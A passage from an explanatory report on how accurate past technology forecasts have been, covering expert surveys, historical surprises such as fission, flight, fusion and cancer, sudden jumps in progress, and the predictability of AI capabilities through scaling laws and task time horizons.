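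These grades don't show whether the dates were right. If the medians were calibrated, about half of the topics would have been realised by their median year. Yokoo says the panels didn't compare predicted and actual years because it is often hard to determine when something was realised. The examples suggest large errors in both directions. In 1977, the experts expected that by 1993 doctors would be able to stop cancers from spreading. By 1992, they expected it in 2007 or 2011, so the date had moved 14 to 18 years later in 15 years. In the ninth survey, they expected general clinical use in 2032.

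Experts also made large errors in the other direction. In early 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Experts in Japan's sixth survey had just given 2015 as their median date for cloning livestock in this way. Yokoo blames the survey method, since a median hides the minority who foresee a breakthrough. The Japanese original of Yokoo's article (2010) adds that the 1971 forecast of cloning by 2000 should be taken to mean only that about half the experts thought it possible in the long run.

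A survey also can't count developments its panels didn't think to include, so the 70% figure doesn't reflect these omissions. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched every survey's list for topics that mention AI. They found 14 in 1992, one in 2005 and none in 2010, two years before neural networks transformed image recognition. There were 44 in 2025. The panels seem to have followed trends in AI research more than they anticipated them.

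### Which fields did best

In Japan's first five surveys, the environment, safety, health care and the life sciences did best if partial successes count, but information and communications technology did best on full successes alone. Transport and energy did badly. Topics that experts expected soon came true more often than distant ones, and topics they considered unimportant came true less often.

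In health and the life sciences, the experts were often too cautious. They expected 46 of the life science topics in the 1992 survey to be realised after 2010, but graders considered 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, where experts also expected many topics to take a long time, only one or two came early. Yokoo reasonably warns that people may be too quick to assume that medical progress must be slow, but many of the topics that came early were only partly realised, like the one on ageing.

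The reasons for failure also differ by field. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, and graders cited them for more than 75% of the unrealised medical topics. In energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology, cost was also a major obstacle. In communications, about 30% of the unrealised topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys failed because another technology did the job instead. In 1992, for instance, experts expected an international digital telephone network (ISDN) to cover almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary.

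Experts were sometimes right about what people would want but wrong about how they would get it. In 1987 and 1992, they predicted large solar panels made from amorphous silicon that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. That forecast failed, even though manufacturers now sell large crystalline silicon panels that pass 20%. In contrast, a 1971 forecast of a worldwide computer network for booking travel and hotels named no technology, and the graders counted it as a success. A field's score therefore depends partly on whether the experts described a function or a particular device.

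### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technologists from industry and universities to grade the forecasts. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), the judges worked independently and used a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener were thinking). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better. A grade of 3 meant "not yet", so this standard was much stricter than Japan's.

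About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included business computers, cheap worldwide communication and satellite television broadcast directly to homes. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, and another was about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields:

| Field | Share judged correct |
|---|---|
| Computers and communication | About 80% |
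| Health and humans | 50% or less |
| Biotechnology and agriculture | 50% or less |
| Materials | 50% or less |
| Defence | 50% or less |
| Aerospace | 50% or less |
| Infrastructure and transport | 50% or less |
| Environment | 50% or less |
| Lifestyle | 50% or less |

Health forecasts were fairly accurate in Japan when partial successes counted, but not here. Much of this difference probably comes from the grading, since computing and communications forecasts are the most accurate in Japan too when only full successes count.

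Albright attributes the better record of the computing forecasts to trends that were already steady in 1967. Capabilities were rising and costs were falling, so a forecaster could work out what would become affordable. This fits the hindcasts of transistor costs, but the list alone can't confirm it, because some of the computing forecasts may have been easier. Many companies already used computers in 1967, whereas nobody had ever put a person into hibernation for months.

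Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser rejects a milder reading, in which they gave most items a 65–90% chance, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That allows chances of up to 83%, so the main hundred should have been more likely than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

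### What makes a forecast more accurate

Fye and colleagues (2013) graded a large collection of published technology forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Those about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the data did not show why.

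Kott and Perconti (2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, with forecasts about information technologies much more accurate than those about technologies meant to have physical effects, such as weapons.

These results agree with Albright's and with Japan's strict grades, so information technology's lead does not depend on one panel of judges. But all four records cover roughly the same decades, when transistors were getting cheaper unusually fast. They are closer to one observation of a fast, steady trend than to four separate tests of whether computing is predictable in general.

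The finding about quantitative methods may also partly reflect the questions they were used on. Forecasters use quantitative methods where good data exist and turn to experts where data are lacking, and subjects with good data may be easier to forecast by any method.

### The case that these records teach little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed this literature for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to find out how far the organization could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He concluded that he could learn very little about this from the old records.

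Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. A forecaster in 1964 said that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Another said that by 2000 there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A program that passes IQ tests and can do nothing else might or might not count. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, and it was about 3% too high. Even a precise forecast can be hard to grade if nobody kept the right statistics. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the graders found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

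Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Researchers can rarely compare the forecasts with a baseline, such as what ordinary educated people would have said at the time. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess baselines that Fye and colleagues used. He adds that forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate, since hardly anybody planned to check their forecasts.

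Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts from Mullins (2018), who had worked on the 2013 study. Mullins registered the plan in advance to avoid adjusting the analysis to fit the results. Muehlhauser found the follow-up's results hard to learn from too, partly for the same reasons.

Muehlhauser thought more highly of the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts carefully worded questions about politics and economics and scored their probabilities. Muehlhauser checked the scores, which people often cite as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance beyond five years, and found that accuracy fell towards chance less steeply than he had assumed. Few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in 2005. The questions also concerned things like election results and defence spending, so the results are weak evidence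 about forecasts of inventions.

Muehlhauser's objections apply strongly to headline figures such as Japan's 70%, because without probabilities or a baseline nobody can tell whether 70% is impressive. They apply less to evidence that does not need a baseline. For example, forecasters kept pushing back the date by which they expected the spread of cancer to be preventable, and Kahn and Wiener's claims were strong enough to compare with the results.

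His objections also don't show that long-range forecasting is impossible. They mostly describe careless record-keeping, which forecasters can fix by writing precise questions and stating probabilities, though they then have to wait ten years or more for the results. Open Philanthropy decided to keep making numerical forecasts about its own grants so that it could eventually learn from them.

### Why graders disagree about futurists

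People who publish predictions under their own names have an even more disputed record. Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, graded the accuracy of well-known futurists, using a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing the names himself. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. For others, including the architect Buckminster Fuller, he found too few predictions to give a meaningful score, but those he could check were mostly wrong.

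Luu found that the futurists with poor records tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything, and didn't study their past mistakes. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He believed it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu puts the real figure at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. The forecasters Luu graded higher, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the leaders of Microsoft in its early decades, knew their own subject deeply. But Luu picked them from memory, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison.

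Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a milder conclusion in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He commissioned the research firm Arb to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought Heinlein had done badly but Asimov's record was impressive. He saw no reason in the results to dismiss long-range forecasts of AI.

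Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they graded almost entirely different people, and a few individuals can't represent futurists in general. The standard of grading matters at least as much. Kurzweil's supporters have claimed that 86% of his predictions were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off. Luu's figure of 7% comes from grading the list that one of those supporters, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, had cited.

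Borderline cases alone can't explain such a gap. One grader must be accepting anything that resembles the prediction, while the other requires everything it described to have happened by the date it gave. Japan's 1992 survey shows how much the standard can matter even when the same panels do the grading. By 2009, 10% of its topics had fully come true and 68% had at least partly come true, so someone could honestly give either figure as the survey's success rate.

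Graders also have to decide how much credit an easy prediction deserves. Luu gave the best score, 100%, to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly makes conservative predictions and bets against people who have made rash ones. That is a sensible way to win bets, but a funder choosing between new technologies would learn little from a forecaster who mostly predicts that nothing dramatic will happen.

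## When has progress surprised the experts?

Four famous, well-documented cases show what went wrong when experts failed badly, which success rates like Japan's don't. Nuclear fission and powered flight came sooner than leading experts expected, while fusion power and a general cure for cancer still haven't been achieved, decades after the dates people hoped for.

### Nuclear fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about splitting atoms. *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Nine years later, on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

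Rutherford had good evidence for part of his claim. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but almost every proton missed, so the experiment used much more energy than it produced. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, calls the remark perfectly reasonable in this context. But his evidence concerned only one way of transforming atoms, while the reported sentence covered all of them. Two days after the speech, Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable in a New Zealand newspaper, gave the conclusion without mentioning protons.

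The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London and was annoyed by it. Soon afterwards he thought of using neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being pushed away. If one neutron split a nucleus and released two more, those could split two more nuclei, and the process could continue. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any element in which this would work, and the several he tried did not. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that there was no longer any reason to maintain the patent. That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper on the barium they had found in uranium after bombarding it with neutrons, which had split the uranium nuclei.

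A forecaster in 1933 could have known that nuclei held enormous amounts of energy, because physicists could calculate it from atomic masses. Rutherford had added a discussion of this to his textbook in 1930. She could also have known about neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. But she could not have known whether any nucleus released more neutrons than it absorbed. Uranium does, but no trend pointed to it. A sensible forecast would have given nuclear power a small chance of arriving within ten years, with very large effects if it did. Rutherford's forecast, read broadly, was wrong about whether the technology would ever exist.

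Even after fission was discovered, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Fermi's number was perhaps reasonable, but calling it remote would have led most listeners to ignore the possibility. Anyone who had waited for proof that fission was possible would have had less than four years to prepare for the first reactor, and six and a half for the first bomb.

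The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction cites, argues instead that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared an early release of the energy. It is hard to prove what he privately believed, but if Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous failed forecast did not reflect what he expected.

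### Powered flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright went home from North Carolina in August 1901 disappointed with their new glider, which had much less lift than they had calculated. In an account quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, a history of their gliders, Wilbur said he had predicted at the time that men would fly one day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. They made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903.

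The Wright brothers already suspected that the published figures they had used to calculate lift were wrong. That winter they tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and found that one standard number, which engineers had relied on for over a century, was about 50% too high. Their 1902 glider flew well. Wilbur had been right that people would fly, but he misjudged when because he took an error in the tables as a measure of how far they still had to go. A few weeks of cheap experiments corrected the error.

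The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would let people fly long distances, and he considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He published the claim in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and included a version in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). His main argument was that if an inventor doubles every length of a flying machine, its volume and weight go up eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. An inventor might build a machine the size of a watch that could carry a button, but larger copies would lift proportionally less until one could not lift itself.

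The law is correct but doesn't support his conclusion. Lift also increases with the square of speed, so a machine twice as big only has to fly about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). Newcomb calculated that a wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, and asked how the pilot would stop without falling. The Wrights used about 510 square feet of wing, five times as much, and so needed only about 45 feet per second. Otto Lilienthal had already made some 2,000 glides in the 1890s, landing safely until a crash killed him. When Newcomb asked whether existing technology could power an aeroplane, he considered steam and electricity but not petrol engines, which were already driving cars. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that one could avoid the size problem by changing the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb accepted this, but doubted that anyone could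 combine the forces of many small machines.

A careful forecaster in 1903 could have known all of this except the Wrights' unpublished measurements. Newcomb was wrong about whether the technology could be built with the means available. But in the 1903 article, according to Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces that let people fly between continents. In the later book he weakened this to "not impossible", though the Wrights had by then been flying for more than two years.

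Wilbur forecast poorly even after his own success. In a January 1908 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*), he predicted that an independent solution to the problem of flying would take at least five years. That same month Henri Farman flew a circuit of more than a kilometre in France, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Whether these solutions were independent is debatable, since French builders knew something of the Wrights' designs.

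### Fusion power

In fusion, light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the sun. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Hydrogen bombs already used fusion, and fission had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years, so the forecast probably seemed cautious.

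The comparison with fission was misleading. A fission chain reaction starts at room temperature once enough uranium is in the right arrangement. A practical fusion reactor has to heat gas to more than 100 million degrees and hold it together long enough to release more energy than it took to heat. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated how hot and dense the gas must be, and for how long, although his report was secret until 1957. The machines of the time fell short of his figures by an enormous factor, and nobody had a record of improvement from which to estimate how long closing the gap would take.

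Experts have also misread their own results. In January 1958 British scientists announced signs of fusion in a machine called ZETA, and Cockcroft, who had split lithium, told reporters he was 90% certain. The scientists withdrew the claim within months.

| Stated in | By | Expected | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | A method of controlled fusion | By 1975 |
| 1976 | US energy research agency | A demonstration reactor | 1990 to 2005, depending on the budget |
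| 1980 | US Congress | A demonstration plant | Around 2000 |
| 2006 | ITER, an international experimental reactor in France | First operation | 2016 |
| 2016 | ITER | First operation | 2025 |
| 2023 | Helion, a US company | Electricity for Microsoft | 2028 |
| 2024 | ITER | Start of research | 2034 |
| 2024 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a US company | A commercial power plant | Early 2030s |

Between 2006 and 2024, ITER's planned start date moved back by 18 years. Comparing the old and new dates is slightly unfair, because the new plan starts with a more complete machine. Even then, ITER will not generate electricity. Fusion companies give earlier dates, but they need to attract investors.

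The 1976 American plan is harder to count as a failure because its forecast depended on funding. It listed several budgets, with a date for a demonstration reactor under each except the lowest, which was never expected to lead to one. US funding later fell below even that level, so nobody can tell whether the larger budgets would have produced a reactor by 1990.

Fusion physics progressed steadily for a while. Researchers combine the gas's density, temperature and holding time into one figure, and the best result doubled about every two years between the late 1960s and the 1990s. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Then the trend stalled, largely because the next step needed a much bigger and more expensive machine. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet after hitting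 it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Bhabha was right that controlled fusion was possible, but forecasts of its date and cost were wrong.

### A cure for cancer

On 9 December 1969 a campaign group's full-page advertisement in American newspapers told President Nixon that he could cure cancer and suggested doing so by the country's 200th birthday, in 1976. It quoted Sidney Farber, a doctor who had produced the first remissions in childhood leukaemia, saying that a cure was close and that the country lacked only will, money and planning like that behind the moon landing. In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken man to the moon, and in December he signed the National Cancer Act.

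Farber had reason to be optimistic. In the 1960s doctors had begun to cure some children with leukaemia and some adults with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, by giving several drugs at once. Many researchers also expected to find that viruses caused human cancers, which would have made vaccines possible.

The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled by 1976, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why the age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. The rate has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. About 70% of American patients now survive at least five years, compared with about half in the mid-1970s, though earlier diagnosis accounts for some of the difference. Childhood leukaemia went from usually fatal to curable in about 90% of cases.

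A careful forecaster in 1971 could have noticed that the cures were for rare cancers, that drugs had done little against the common tumours of the lung, bowel and breast, and that nobody understood what made a cell cancerous. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, said at the time that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws. Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues did not report until 1976 that normal cells carry genes that can turn cancerous. The atomic bomb and the moon landing, by contrast, were engineering projects, and scientists already knew the main principles behind them when the large budgets began.

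The hope for a cure was wrong about timing and effects, and it was also badly posed, because cancer is hundreds of diseases and a cure for one seldom works on another. Most new cancer drugs still fail in trials. Officials have continued to set target dates. In the mid-1980s the Institute aimed to halve the death rate by 2000, but the rate fell by less than a tenth. In 2003 its director set a goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In 2022 President Biden set a goal of halving the death rate within 25 years, which is much closer to the pace of recent decades.

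### Sudden jumps in performance

Four stories can't show how often progress departs from what people expect. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tried to measure one kind of departure by looking for sudden jumps in past performance trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump in years of past progress gained at once:

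Jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a technology last measured 600 units and had been improving by two units a year. Five years later, someone builds a version that reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five have passed, so the jump equals 95 years of progress. The researchers counted jumps of more than 10 years as substantial and more than 100 as large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

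They checked 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of more than 10 years, and 15 had one of more than 100. When they kept only robust jumps of over a century, ten events remained:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
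| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
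| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Several of the events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) involve a threshold. After 1903 the speed of planes grew faster than that of ships, but no plane could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners. If the Wrights' first aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. The missile also had to be a jump, because coasting across an ocean requires a speed of thousands of miles an hour. Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted it.

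Two of the ten came from new physics. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold over a thousand years when nuclear weapons arrived, thousands of times more powerful for their weight. In superconductors, which carry current without resistance, physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that limit, and a year later a related one did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. The theory described one mechanism, which did not fit the new materials, so the physicists, like Newcomb, had shown at most that known means would not work.

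Other jumps depended more on what someone wanted to build. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss. Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall value. The 16 trends in single features averaged 4.6 jumps of more than 10 years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but it is not clear that they made an explosion of a given size cheaper. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, because deaths were already falling and an effective, though very unpleasant, drug already existed.

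Jumps often came with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, which the random-walk model in the cost studies does not assume.

Large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which gives a single trend about a 2% chance of one in 20 years. A funder who follows 30 unrelated trends for 20 years has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one. The rate is probably lower for ordinary trends, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions from friends, online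 forums and people who responded to a cash offer, and had not finished checking about fifty of them. The methodology describes the resulting sample as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers draw through earlier data. On an accelerating curve that fits naval ships well, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, another AI Impacts post, argues more broadly that anyone who can choose the technology, period and measure can find whatever pattern they want. AI Impacts' fixed formula limits this freedom but doesn't remove it.

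### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Most people know about expert error from lists such as Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. It includes a 1903 *New York Times* editorial saying that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The editorial was a joke about a failed test flight and compared inventors' progress with the evolution of birds. The list also quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin as saying in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. That sentence has no known source in his writings, though he did write in 1896 that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning.

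Wilbur Wright's 1901 prediction about human flight has become more pessimistic in retellings. In one account, he said that men would not fly within the brothers' lifetime. In a Paris speech in November 1908, which *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces, he said his prediction had been 50 years. These versions roughly agree, since he was 34 in 1901. Orville remembered the prediction as a thousand years, and Time magazine has printed that version.

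Accurate quotations would still be a biased sample, because people collect them for being wrong. People rarely quote those who correctly said in 1960 that there would be no Moon colony by 1980. Suppose experts make 1,000 statements that some technology will not arrive within 20 years, and 950 are right. A reader who sees only the 50 failures can't tell how often the experts were right, and may conclude that an expert's "not soon" is worthless.

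To get a fair sample, researchers would choose a set of possible technologies and a period, collect every dated expert forecast about them, and only then look up what happened. Vague wording and missing probabilities make this difficult, as the attempts to grade old forecasts showed, but even an imperfect sample would be far better than a collection of quotations.

### Are surprises more often early or late?

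Most existing records can show surprises in only one direction. A list of things that experts called impossible can contain only technologies that came anyway, so every surprise on it came earlier than expected. Kahn and Wiener predicted that a hundred innovations would arrive by 2000, so the only possible surprises were innovations that came late or not at all, and a little over half of the hundred did. AI Impacts counted sudden gains but not stalls, so its data include a period of almost 4,000 years when nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid, which does not count as a surprise.

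Among the dated forecasts that Fye and colleagues graded, errors were about equally likely to be early or late. This is the best available evidence for technologies that someone thought to forecast, though it comes from one study with imperfect records. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees with the common view that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but he points out that railways, cars, computers and mobile phones spread more widely than even some of their promoters expected. The two findings can both be true because he is largely writing about how much people will use a technology, rather than when it will be invented.

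A technology predicted to arrive in 20 years can be at most 20 years early, but there is no limit to how late it can be. A set of forecasts therefore tends to be too optimistic on average even when half of the technologies arrive early, and the average error is meaningless if some never arrive.

Whether a forecast turns out too optimistic or too pessimistic also depends on what counts as a technology's arrival. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* notes that the first version of an invention is almost always terrible. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and regular passenger services began only about a decade later. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. An 1850 forecast that the transatlantic telegraph would arrive in 1860 would have been too pessimistic about the first message and too optimistic about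 routine business use.

Inventions that no one thought to forecast don't appear in any of these records. Newcomb made this point in 1903. He thought that a wise person in 1800, asked to imagine the coming century, would probably have included the airship and the flying machine, but not the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. These surprises are early by definition, so a sample of forecasts will undercount early surprises however carefully researchers collect it.

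## How far can advances in AI be foreseen?

Some measures of AI progress follow steadier trends than the price of solar panels. Before building a larger language model, developers can calculate fairly precisely how well it will predict text. They have been much worse at forecasting when AI would acquire a particular skill, and researchers' estimates of when AI will match people at everything have moved by decades.

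### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Developers measure its errors with the loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right word a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a power law, which people now call a scaling law:

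loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the amount of computing used in training, *a* is a constant, and *b* was about 0.05 in their experiments. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 2 would fall to about 1.78, and the typical probability of the right word would rise from 14% to 17%.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that scaling laws fit dozens of measurements with only tiny deviations, provided developers scale up the model and its training data together. They argue that this makes large investments less risky, because a company can work out what a budget will buy. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

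The law takes the amount of computing as given, just as Wright's law takes production as given, so a forecaster has to predict it separately. Computing has also grown fairly steadily. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the amount used to train the largest models grew four- or fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

The scaling law predicts a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do, which matters more to its users. Ganguli and colleagues note that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on a knowledge test at every size below 6 billion parameters, when guessing would give 25%, but 60% at 280 billion. Each skill accounts for such a small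 part of all text that it can improve sharply while the average loss barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season.

A trained model can also surprise its developers. Users can type anything into it, so some of its skills stay unknown until somebody makes the right request.

Averaging over many skills makes progress look smoother, but the pace can still change. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. The best score on it rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. A forecast that extended the earlier pace from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have predicted about 154 by September 2026. The best model that month scored 167, so the forecast would have been too low by more than a year and a half of progress at the earlier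 rate.

### Do new skills appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called jumps like the one in addition "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that this idea is about prediction. The term covers only abilities that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, so an ability that improves smoothly is not emergent.

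Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case: all-or-nothing scores jump even though the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*⁴. Working backwards from GPT-3's addition scores gives roughly these values of *q*:

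| Size of model | Whole sums right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | Under 1% | Under 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The last column rises much more gradually. The calculation is only illustrative, since a mistake in carrying one digit can spoil the next, but it shows how steady improvement can look sudden. Schaeffer's group found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

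All-or-nothing scoring is a good explanation for many past jumps in AI performance, but knowing this helps forecasters less than it might seem. People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A forecaster also has to know in advance which smooth measure to follow and how high it must go before the skill becomes useful. Some jumps may also be real. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on certain tasks, performance stays near chance until a model's loss falls below a threshold, even on smooth measures.

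*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another explanation. Larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt, and developers then train them to follow instructions, so skills that seem separate may all come from these two improvements. If so, a forecaster could track two general abilities instead of hundreds of specific ones. That would work better for some skills than for others. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI used much smaller models to predict its score on a set of programming problems. But OpenAI also found a reasoning test on which models got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 did well.

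The way a company releases a model can add to the surprise. *Emergence* (2025) describes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a shock even to AI researchers, some of whom had thought its abilities were a decade away or impossible. The underlying model had finished training early that year. Much of what surprised people already existed, but they had no easy way to see it.

### A steady trend and a wide forecast

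METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret than loss. It gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, and compares their success with how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, then after *t* days it will be

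horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(*t*/*D*)

METR found different doubling times depending on when the trend starts. The table extends each trend by two years, counting a working week as 40 hours.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon after two years | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | About 70 hours | Under two weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | About 250 hours | Six weeks |
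| 2024 | 89 days | About 1,570 hours | Nine months |

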